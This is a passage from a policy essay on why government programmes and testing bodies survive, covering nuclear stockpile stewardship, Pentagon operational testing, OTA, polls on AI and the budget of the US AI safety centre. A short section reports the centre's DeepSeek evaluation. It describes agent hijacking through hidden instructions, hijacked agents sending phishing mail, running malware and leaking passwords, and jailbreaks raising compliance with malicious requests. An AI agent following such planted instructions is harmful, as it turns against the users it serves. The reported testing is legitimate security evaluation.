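Missile defence, the station and Cooperative Threat Reduction lasted, and each served a purpose the government of the 1990s wanted. The collider's supporters also offered new purposes, including cancer treatment, better magnets and jobs for defence workers, but some of their claims were wrong. The deputy energy secretary told a congressional committee that work on the collider's magnets had made magnetic resonance imaging possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate in physics, testified that neither the scanners nor the magnet industry had come mainly from accelerators. A new justification apparently has to withstand scrutiny from experts competing for the same money.

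Spending across many congressional districts helped the station survive, but programs could last without it. Cooperative Threat Reduction spent much of its money on work in other countries and lasted more than twenty years in Russia. It was small enough that few people gained by cancelling it, and its supporters could explain in a sentence what would go wrong without it. In size and dependence on access, it resembles an AI safety institute more closely than the station or missile defence does.

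These patterns are weak evidence, because the four programmes differ in too many ways. Suppose that survival had nothing to do with any of their features, and that each feature was present or absent in each programme at the toss of a coin. The chance that a given feature would appear in all three survivors and not in the collider is 1 in 16. For a historian who considers ten such features, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

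$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{10} \approx 0.48$$

A fair sample would also include smaller research projects that ended in the same years without a recorded vote. The classification of the cases is fragile. If one more member had voted against the station in June 1993, Congress might have cancelled it along with the collider. Its foreign partners and widely spread jobs would then seem to be features that don't protect a programme.

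## What happened to earlier government testing and assessment bodies

Apollo, missile defence and the Superconducting Super Collider were projects to build something, whereas AI safety institutes test other people's systems and tell governments what they find. Three US bodies that did similar work fared very differently after the Cold War. The nuclear weapons laboratories lost their main task, but the programme that funds them now has a far larger budget. The Pentagon's office for operational testing survived an attempt to abolish it in 1995, then lost three-quarters of its civilian posts in 2025. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, closed in 1995.

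### Certifying warheads without exploding them

The United States stopped building new nuclear warheads in 1990 and held its last explosive test in 1992. Congress had allowed up to 18 more tests before a ban took effect in 1996, but neither President Bush nor President Clinton held any. The end of production and testing removed most of the Cold War work of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that designed the weapons. Mosher (1997), in *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, notes that scientists had used most tests to develop new designs and had rarely exploded a weapon to find out whether a defect mattered.

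The laboratories' new task was to keep the existing warheads working for decades. Mosher compares it to maintaining a fleet of cars without ever starting an engine. The Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, named this work the Stockpile Stewardship and Management Program.

The work starts with surveillance, in which technicians take sample warheads apart and look for signs of ageing. Tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion, decays by about 5.5% a year, so crews replace it on a schedule. Engineers can test most non-nuclear parts in a laboratory. The plutonium core, or pit, is harder to judge. Very little of the plutonium decays in a human lifetime, but the decay leaves pockets of helium and knocks atoms out of place. If that changed how the pit implodes, the weapon's first stage might fail to ignite the second, and a warhead designed to yield several hundred kilotons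 might yield less than one kiloton.

To find out whether a change matters, scientists run experiments that each imitate a small part of a nuclear explosion. At Los Alamos, X-ray machines take pictures of a mock pit as explosives crush it. Lasers at Livermore's National Ignition Facility compress tiny capsules of fuel until the fuel fuses. In Nevada, scientists detonate explosives against plutonium in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Computer simulations then combine the results with records of past nuclear tests to predict how an aged warhead would perform. If they predict poor performance, the production plants repair or replace the affected part.

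Each year, the three laboratory directors report whether the warheads are still safe and reliable and whether any problem requires an explosive test. The energy and defence secretaries pass the reports to the president with their own conclusions. Clinton ordered this assessment in 1995, and Congress made it law in 2002. Victor Reis, the official who designed the stewardship programme, said in 2009 that it had completed some 13 certifications without a nuclear test (Dixon, 2014, *The Artisanal Nuke*). The energy department also kept the ability to resume testing within three years if a president asked.

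### Why Clinton kept all three laboratories

With no new weapons to design, the government could save money by consolidating its design laboratories. AIP's *CBO Paper Looks at DOE’s Nuclear Weapons Labs* (1994) describes an option to move all design work to one laboratory, end tests and cancel the National Ignition Facility, which together would have saved $365 million a year from 1999. In 1995 a panel commissioned by the Energy Department concluded that the laboratories could review each other's work adequately without a second design laboratory.

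Clinton nevertheless announced on 25 September 1995 that he would keep all three weapons labs. AIP's *All Three DOE Nuclear Weapons Labs Win Support of President* (1995) quotes the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, as saying that "our major customer, the Department of Defense", was not comfortable without an independent check on Los Alamos. Livermore would provide that check. A White House review also cited a University of California panel that wanted to keep all three labs for about ten years, because the science of certifying weapons without tests was still immature. The university ran Los Alamos and Livermore, so its panel was not neutral.

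Clinton also wanted a treaty banning all nuclear tests. O'Leary said that a country giving up tests had to be able to declare its weapons safe and reliable. Only the laboratories could give that assurance, so Clinton needed their cooperation to pursue the treaty. He signed it a year later.

Some critics thought the new programme was larger than necessary, arguing that existing facilities, closer inspection and regular replacement of parts would keep the arsenal reliable. Mosher estimated that their version would have saved about $2 billion by 2002. The critics also thought the new machines would undermine the test ban by preserving the ability to design weapons. Supporters answered that the laboratories could not attract good scientists without interesting work. The dispute was partly about whether the government was paying to assess its warheads or to keep its laboratories going. These purposes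 were hard to separate because the assessment depended on the scientists' judgement.

### Where the money went

Spending on warheads fell in the early 1990s as the plants that made them wound down, but did not keep falling. Mosher put the cost of stewardship and management at $3.9 billion in fiscal 1997 and reported plans for at least $4 billion a year until 2010. After inflation, that was only slightly less than the Cold War average for similar work. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Nuclear Weapons Activities* (2025) lists $15.9 billion for fiscal 2022, $19.1 billion for 2024 and $19.3 billion for 2025. The request for 2026 was $24.9 billion, including $4.8 billion from a one-time spending law.

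Prices rose by about 80% between 1997 and 2024, so the budget grew to about 2.7 times its 1997 size after inflation. The two accounts are not fully comparable, because the recent one includes security, transport and pensions. Without those items, the budget still more than doubled.

Most of this growth did not go to the science that replaced testing. In 1997 the department planned to spend about half of its $4 billion a year on stewardship, the research side. That half would be about $3.6 billion in 2024 prices. The closest category in 2024, research, technology and engineering, received $3.3 billion. The budget for rebuilding the capacity to make warhead parts doubled from $2.9 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2024. The categories have changed too much for a precise comparison, but the research budget looks roughly flat after inflation, while production spending has grown as the government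 modernizes its arsenal.

Stewardship's costs also hardly depended on the size of the arsenal. Mosher estimated that cutting the planned arsenal by two-thirds, to about 1,000 warheads, would not reduce the stewardship budget, because scientists need the same machines and skills to understand one warhead as thousands. Congress would therefore have saved little here if the rivalry had eased. Evaluation capacity for AI also has high fixed costs, so a government that worried less about China could not shrink it in proportion.

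### The Pentagon's independent tester

Congress made testing part of the process of buying conventional weapons. In 1971 it began requiring the Pentagon to report the results of operational tests, which try out weapons in realistic combat conditions. According to the National Academies, the Pentagon told the army, navy and air force to assign this testing to commands independent of the developers. Those commands still reported to the chiefs of the services that wanted the weapons. In 1983, after a 91 to 5 vote in the Senate, Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation.

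The U.S. Code gives the director unusual independence. The president appoints a civilian to the post "without regard to political affiliation", with the Senate's consent, and must tell Congress the reasons for removing a director. The director sets testing policy, reviews all operational testing and its budgets, and can take concerns directly to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval. The director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons.

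The office also has a required role in decisions to buy major weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon cannot go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batch, until operational testing is complete. The director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works, but the Pentagon can still buy the weapon even if the report is damning.

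Legal standing did not guarantee good tests either. In 1988 GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* concluded that much of the testing under the office's oversight used inadequate methods and that its findings tended to make the weapons look better than they were. GAO thought the office had fallen short of what Congress wanted when it created the office.

In 1995, House Republicans trying to shrink the Pentagon bureaucracy wanted to repeal the office's charter, even though Dick Cheney, the defence secretary during the Gulf War, had credited independent testing with saving more lives in that war than perhaps any other initiative. Senator William Roth, a Delaware Republican, objected that repeal would not remove the need for realistic tests and would leave it unclear who approved them (Congressional Record, 1995). The Senate had unanimously backed the office in August, but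 the final bill revoked its charter (Congressional Record, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1996*, 1995).

Clinton vetoed that bill on 28 December. His first objection was that it ordered the deployment of a national missile defence by 2003 (White House, 1995). He signed a replacement in February 1996 (Clinton, *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1996*, 1996), and the office's charter was still in force a year later (U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 1996). The dispute over missile defence may therefore have helped the office survive. In 1997 the Pentagon proposed changing the office's practices to get weapons into service faster and more cheaply (GAO, *Test and Evaluation*, 1997).

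### Thirty posts out of 126

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to eliminate "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He estimated savings of more than $300 million a year and said the old arrangement slowed the delivery of weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. Its budget fell by almost 80%, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), which published a letter of protest from two Democrats on the armed services committees.

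GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The order also ended the office's support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that managed its test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. The number of weapons programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. By January 2026 the office had 45 civilian posts, according to GAO, up by half since the cut but still about a third of the original number.

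Hegseth's order spared only the functions that the statute required, and a statute with wording such as "monitor and review" can require very little. Congress responded in the defence law for fiscal 2026 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

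The Pentagon can also avoid the required decision by buying a weapon through its "middle tier" route, which skips some of the usual steps to get new weapons into use quickly. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list in February 2026, even though Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The office's staff told GAO that the services might be able to use this route to avoid testing.

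*Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome helped prompt the cuts. This evidence is thin, and the administration was cutting staff across the government that year. But the official reason for the cuts was speed, which is easier to argue for during a military rivalry. The office lost most of its staff while the rivalry with China was intense.

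### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to write studies for its committees on subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons. In fiscal 1995, its last full year, it had a budget of $22 million and about 140 permanent staff. Republicans had just won both houses and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own budget.

Critics who wanted to close the office argued mainly that other bodies did some of the same research and that some of its topics were not strictly technological. AIP reported that Senator Connie Mack, a Florida Republican, held both views, though he praised the office's work. Senator Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, also made the second argument. Other Republicans defended the office, including Senators Orrin Hatch and Charles Grassley. Grassley had helped write the 1983 law that created the Pentagon's testing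 office.

The House voted to transfer the functions of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million from the Library of Congress's budget, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). This would have saved little money, so the aim was probably as much to show that Congress would close one of its own offices as to cut spending. On 20 July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against an attempt to save the office. A week later, negotiators from both houses agreed on a budget for Congress that, for the first time in nearly 25 years, included no money for OTA, according to Sternberg's *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*.

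Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so the office is still authorized but has no appropriation. GAO has continued part of the office's work by producing technology assessments since 2002.

### Does a required decision protect a testing body?

One explanation for these outcomes is that a testing body lasts when a decision legally depends on its findings and a powerful customer wants them. The weapons laboratories met both conditions. The Office of Technology Assessment met neither, because Congress could vote on any bill without waiting for a study, and the committees that requested its studies mostly did not control its budget.

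The size of a testing body seems to depend more on having a customer for its work than on having a legal mandate. The Pentagon's testing office is the most informative case, because it had a legal role but no reliable customer. Its main reader was the defence secretary, who in 2025 wanted less of its work. The law kept the office open, but with only a quarter of its posts. The Pentagon was already the laboratories' customer in 1995, when its wishes helped to save the third laboratory, seven years before the law required the yearly assessment.

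The statute probably still made a difference in 1995. The testing office and the Office of Technology Assessment were about the same size, and the same Congress tried to abolish both within six months. The Senate unanimously backed the testing office but voted against rescuing the Office of Technology Assessment. Roth could argue that someone would have to approve weapons tests even if the testing office closed, an argument that did not apply to studies Congress was free to ignore. This advantage was not decisive, since the testing office lost in the final negotiations and kept its charter only after a veto.

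A wish to protect jobs would explain Clinton's decision to keep all three laboratories just as well as the Pentagon's need for a second opinion does. The laboratories had thousands of employees and were represented by powerful senators. Los Alamos and most of Sandia are in New Mexico, and in 1995 one of the state's senators, Pete Domenici, chaired both the Senate Budget Committee and the subcommittee that funded the laboratories. Livermore is in California, which has the most electoral votes of any state, and Clinton was up for reelection in 1996.

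Jobs alone did not save every part of the weapons complex. The department consolidated production at four sites, and the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which had made plutonium pits and employed thousands of people, became a wildlife refuge. Rocky Flats also had serious safety and pollution problems, so it is not a clean comparison. Jobs cannot explain the difference between the testing office and the Office of Technology Assessment, since neither had many employees or a home state. The required decision and the payroll could each explain why the laboratories survived, and three cases are too few to say which mattered more.

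Another possibility is that a testing body lasts when its customer likes its findings. The laboratories have told presidents every year that the arsenal is sound and needs no explosive testing, which suits a government that wants both a working deterrent and a ban on testing. The Pentagon's testing office exists to find faults in weapons that the services have already decided they want, and doing that job honestly makes it opponents among the people who decide its budget. An AI safety institute would be in a similar position if its tests began to delay products.

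### Where AI differs

If a test goes badly, the government can repair a nuclear warhead it owns or refuse to buy a missile or an aircraft. Private companies develop advanced AI models and sell them to the public, so no one has to act on a bad result unless a law requires it, and today's institutes mostly lack such a law. Government purchasing is the closest equivalent to the Pentagon's required decision. A rule that agencies could buy only tested models would create demand for an institute's testing, but it would not cover models that people use at home or at work.

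Ownership also gives testers access. The weapons laboratories hold the designs, the materials and the records of every past American test. An AI safety institute usually has only the access a company grants, and may never learn how the company trained its model.

The laboratories' task is also unusually stable. They expected to maintain about seven types of warhead for decades, so a measurement from the 1980s can still be useful, and one assessment a year is enough. AI tests go out of date much faster, and an annual report would describe models that companies had already replaced. A required decision for AI would have to apply to each important release, giving developers a steady reason to lobby against it.

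Developers could also try to avoid such a rule, as the armed services can with the middle-tier route. If a law required tests only above a certain size or cost, a company could release a model just below the limit or describe a new system as an update to an old one. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the tester decide which models to examine, just as the Pentagon's director can already decide which programmes count as major. That would help only if the tester had enough staff to examine the models it chose.

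## Opinion polls on space, defence and AI

A testing body without a powerful customer or a large payroll might still survive if voters want it. Apollo is weak evidence for this, because polls from the 1960s do not support the common memory of it as a popular programme.

### Apollo was less popular than people remember

Roger Launius, a space historian at the Smithsonian Institution, collected polls from the Apollo era in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). When pollsters asked whether the government should pay to send astronauts to the Moon, more than half of respondents said yes only in October 1965. More than half said Apollo was worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the first landing, when 53% did. *The Myth of America's Love Affair with the Moon* gives each date as the only time Apollo had majority support, and the two claims are compatible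 because they come from different questions. NASA's budget fell after both dates.

The table shows how much the answers depended on what else the question mentioned. The figures come from the National Research Council's *Public and Stakeholder Attitudes* (2014), an essay in The New Atlantis, and Gallup's 1999 review of its own polls. Gallup and Harris conducted most of the surveys.

| Date | Question, shortened | Share agreeing (%) |
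|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | Spend $40 billion, about $225 a person, to send a man to the Moon? | about 33 |
| June 1961 | Is it very important to be ahead of Russia in space? | 51 |
| 1964 | Should Americans "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon? | 26 |
| 1965 | Do everything possible, regardless of cost, to be first on the Moon? | 39 |
| 1965 | Is reaching the Moon before Russia among your top three priorities for government? | 4 |
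| February 1967 | Is it important to try to reach the Moon before Russia? | 33 |
| 1967 | Is the space programme worth $4 billion a year? | about 33 |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39 |

In the spring of 1961, soon after Gagarin's flight, half of Americans thought it very important to lead Russia in space, but only a third would pay the estimated cost of a Moon landing. By 1967, only a third thought it important to reach the Moon first. The 1961 and 1967 questions differ too much to prove that support declined, but a majority never wanted to win the race at its estimated cost.

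Harris also asked whether people would continue the space programme at its present rate if the Russians were not in space. The New Atlantis compared the answers with those to the question about $4 billion a year and concluded that the rivalry had raised support only slightly. The comparison probably understates the effect, because the $4 billion question mentioned the cost, which tends to reduce support, and the question about the Russians' absence did not.

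### A decade of funding without a majority

Apollo could go ahead partly because people who thought it too expensive did not necessarily want to cut it. In the summer of 1965, a third of Americans wanted a smaller space budget, 16% wanted a larger one, and about half wanted neither. Over the next three and a half years, the share in favour of cuts rose only to 40%. Launius describes the public mood as general acquiescence and argues that the government chose Apollo for its own Cold War reasons.

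Few voters were likely to punish politicians over space policy. The National Research Council notes that when the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and specialists usually settle it among themselves. It estimates that since the early 1980s fewer than one in ten American adults have been both very interested in space and well informed about it.

Because of that same indifference, members of Congress had little reason to fear a backlash when official support for NASA weakened and they cut its budget in 1967. Harris's 1965 poll was one of the few in which supporters of the space programme outnumbered opponents, but between 51% and 58% of respondents still preferred each alternative use of the money they were asked about.

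Apollo became popular after the spending had stopped. In 1979, 47% of Americans said the effort to land on the Moon had been worth it, and by 2009 the figure was 71%. Public support for spaceflight also did not depend on rivalry. In 1988, during the Cold War, 71% thought joint missions with the Soviet Union were a good idea.

### The thermostat model

Military spending is a better place to look for a link between a rival and public opinion, because people pay more attention to it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public reacts to a budget much as a thermostat reacts to a room, calling for heat only while the temperature is below its setting. In his model,

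$$R = P^* - P$$

where $P^*$ is the level of spending the public prefers, $P$ is the actual level, and $R$ is the relative preference, meaning how much more or less people want than they are getting. Pollsters can only observe $R$, by asking whether the government spends too much or too little.

Suppose the public prefers spending of 100, on an invented scale, and the government spends 80. $R$ is 20, and people want more. If the government raises spending to 95, $R$ drops to 5. Support for an increase mostly disappears, although nobody has changed their mind about the right level. If the rival then makes peace and the preferred level falls to 85, $R$ becomes −10 and people want cuts. If the government cuts spending to 80, $R$ rises to 5 and people want a little more.

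Wlezien tested this on American surveys from 1977 to 1991. He measured $R$ as net support, the percentage who said the country spent too little on defence minus the percentage who said it spent too much. His estimate of the change in net support from one year to the next is

$$\Delta R_t = 11.53 + 0.66\,\Delta D_t + 0.60\,\Delta D_{t-1} - 2.70\,A_t$$

Here $D$ is net dislike of the Soviet Union (the percentage of people who disliked it minus the percentage who liked it), and $A$ is the percentage change in defence appropriations after inflation. Both fear of the rival and the budget affected net support. A ten-point fall in net dislike reduced net support by 6.6 points that year and 6 points the next, and each 1% increase in appropriations reduced it by 2.7 points.

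The equation gives a rough idea of what happens when a rivalry ends. Suppose net dislike falls by 20 points in one year and stays there. If Congress keeps the budget flat after inflation, net support falls by about 2 points in the first year (11.53 − 13.2) and by less than 1 in the second. If Congress cuts the budget by 5% in both years, each cut adds 13.5 points, so net support rises by about 12 points in the first year and 13 in the second. The cuts would therefore rebuild demand for defence spending even though the rival was no more threatening than before.

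The exact coefficients are uncertain because there are only 15 years of data, but the pattern seems to be general. *Representing Defense* found it in five democracies, along with evidence that public opinion influences defence budgets. The role of the rival is more doubtful. *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending* (2003) concluded that the public reacted to changes in American but not Soviet belligerence. If so, leaders who justify a programme by pointing to a rival may be creating some of the public support they appear to be following.

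Public opinion responds to spending like a thermostat only if people notice the budget. Wlezien found that this model worked poorly for space and foreign aid. Even on familiar subjects such as health and education, people responded reliably only to total spending on social programmes, not to the money Congress gave each subject. An AI testing institute is far smaller than any of these. If Congress halved its budget, very few people would know, so public demand would be unlikely to rise.

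### AI safety rules against speed and against China

In a nationally representative Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group that works on technological competition, 80% of US adults said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Another 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates the results to September 2025.

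Gallup asked respondents to choose between AI rules and faster development, without mentioning a rival. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% of respondents must have both said this and preferred rules to speed, so most Americans support both aims when a pollster does not make them choose.

Two later polls did name China. Balara (2025) reported a Fox News survey of registered voters, published in December 2025, in which eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". This wording makes caution easy to choose because it omits the possibility that caution might lose the United States its lead. Change Research posed the trade-off more directly, asking 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 to choose between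 stricter rules and the American lead. A majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats.

Respondents can answer differently when pollsters ask them to compare dangers. In an older survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, a plurality thought Americans faced a greater risk from the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI than from rapid AI development at home. The group concluded that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions, though rapid development was still a minority position. It had asked only which prospect was worse, whereas Change Research asked what to do about AI at home.

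How much importance Americans appear to place on leading in AI also depends on the response scale. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests strong public commitment to the race. But when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Adding the "somewhat" group gives 77%, close to Gallup's 79%. About a third of Americans can therefore count as supporters of the race or as lukewarm about it, depending on how a pollster groups the answers.

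Support for safety does not seem to depend on the rivalry. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to put a high value on American leadership (34% against 54% in Pew's survey) but more likely to want to keep safety rules (88% against 79% in Gallup's). The pattern by age is similar. People under 30 were less than half as likely as those over 65 to value leadership highly, and the Fox News survey found voters under 30 more inclined towards caution than the oldest voters. All these polls are American and are a poor guide to Britain, where the government justifies AISI mainly as protection for the public.

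Wording matters just as much when polls ask who should do the testing. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to and 37% wanted each company to. Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds overwhelmingly support a government-designed safety test. People may favour a government test mostly when independent testing isn't an option. Gallup's 48% is probably the better estimate of how many Americans specifically want an AI safety institute to do the testing.

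### Support for an aim and its place in a budget

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Fortune 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). This suggests that politicians seeking public support for AI testing would do better to talk about control than about China.

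However, respondents could rate every aim as highly important, whereas budgets require choosing between them. For decades, NASA was popular but a low priority. In 2013, 73% of Americans viewed it favourably, but when Pew asked in 2004 about 22 possible priorities for the president and Congress, expanding the space programme came last, with 10% calling it a top priority. None of these AI surveys asked people to choose between testing AI models and spending the money on hospitals, the armed forces or lower taxes, so they cannot show how AI testing would rank.

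Even voters who feel strongly about AI may have no obvious way to act on their views. In the September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, so neither party has much to gain from funding testing. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Congress could satisfy much of that demand by setting rules for companies, without increasing the budget of the institute that tests their models.

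## The US AI safety institute under three names

Congress gave the American AI safety institute $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Although its funding stayed the same over that period, its official purpose moved from making AI safe towards beating foreign competitors, three directors left, and it stopped publishing its reports on individual models.

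### Founding under Biden

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, to coincide with a British summit on AI safety. The Commerce Department housed it in NIST, which writes technical standards but does not regulate companies. The institute was to develop tests for advanced models, write guidance for their makers and study the risks. Officials argued that safe AI would win public trust, which would speed up adoption and so help the economy.

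Rivalry was already part of the argument in October 2024, when Biden issued a national security memorandum on keeping the American lead in AI. The memorandum also made the institute the government's main contact for companies that volunteered models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed access agreements with the institute that August. Late in 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

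No statute established the institute, and Lewis found that agencies of this kind were about twice as likely to close. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. The institute kept running because it was an office of NIST and Congress was still funding it.

### The first renaming

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to compare American and adversary systems, look for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence in imported models, and oppose foreign rules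 that would burden American companies. A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration also called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line.

The institute continued to test for dangerous abilities under its new name, so a technical employee working on hacking tasks could have done much the same job before and after June 2025. But the official justification for funding that work had partly shifted to competition with China.

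The centre's staff is small. By the Institute for Progress's cost estimate, a budget of $11 million would pay for about 29 people. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), told a House hearing in July 2026 that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wanted the centre to attract them for "tours of duty", a few years of public service. This may be a realistic way to recruit, but the centre would have to replace its experts every few years.

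### What the centre found in Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 the centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable R1 model had startled American investors that January. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test of ability. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also did about as well as DeepSeek for 35% less on average across 13 benchmarks, though DeepSeek was known for its low cost.

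Other tests covered security, including "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common method of getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The staff also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims four times as often as the American ones.

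The centre's staff later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

This work depends on rivalry more directly than anything else the centre does. Without that rivalry, nobody would need the federal government to compare the price of DeepSeek with that of GPT-5-mini. The hijacking tests would still be useful, because a company that gives an agent access to its email needs to know whether a stranger can take over the agent, whichever country the model came from. Perhaps half of the evaluation would therefore keep its value.

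Chinese models are also convenient to test. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the centre could run them without the company's permission. For most leading American models, the centre depends on voluntary agreements. An unflattering report on DeepSeek offends no American company, so if the centre came under pressure to avoid controversy, it would probably cut evaluations of Chinese models last.

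Evaluation results can weaken or strengthen the case for funding. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as evidence of American dominance, which is good news but a weak reason to spend more on testing. The security findings are a better reason, because buyers and government agencies can act on them.

### The request for fiscal 2027

In spring 2026, the administration asked Congress to increase the centre's funding from $11.0 million in fiscal 2026 to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The officials gave the purpose as accelerating American AI, its adoption abroad and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The planned work included tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analysis of the most advanced Chinese models.

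The official figures differ slightly. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress provided "up to $10 million" for fiscal 2026, while NIST's baseline is $11.0 million. The Institute for Progress estimates roughly $15 million, which may include money from other sources. For 2027, the House Science Committee's hearing charter, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), gives a total of $27 million because it omits $0.9 million of general adjustments that NIST's officials counted as part of the centre's increase.

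According to the charter, about $11 million of the new money would go to evaluating American and foreign systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". The request would also pay for 34 new posts in NIST's AI work.

The administration wanted to spend less on nearly everything else at NIST. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Gates and Szakal.

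| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | House version for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes, including the centre | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction and repairs | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

The total exaggerates the proposed cut, because more than a third of the 2026 budget went to one-time projects picked by members of Congress. The laboratory line, which is the better measure, would fall by 14%, or by 16% without the centre, whose $17.0 million increase would offset only about an eighth of the loss. Quantum research would drop from $90 million to $62 million. The parent agency's biotechnology budget would fall by a third, from $57 million to $38 million, while the centre, which tests whether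 AI can help someone make a biological weapon, would grow.

The administration also asked to raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, from $235 million to $450 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). That increase alone is more than 12 times the centre's. Export controls are meant to slow a rival directly, whereas governments use testing mainly to learn where they stand.

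### What Congress did with it

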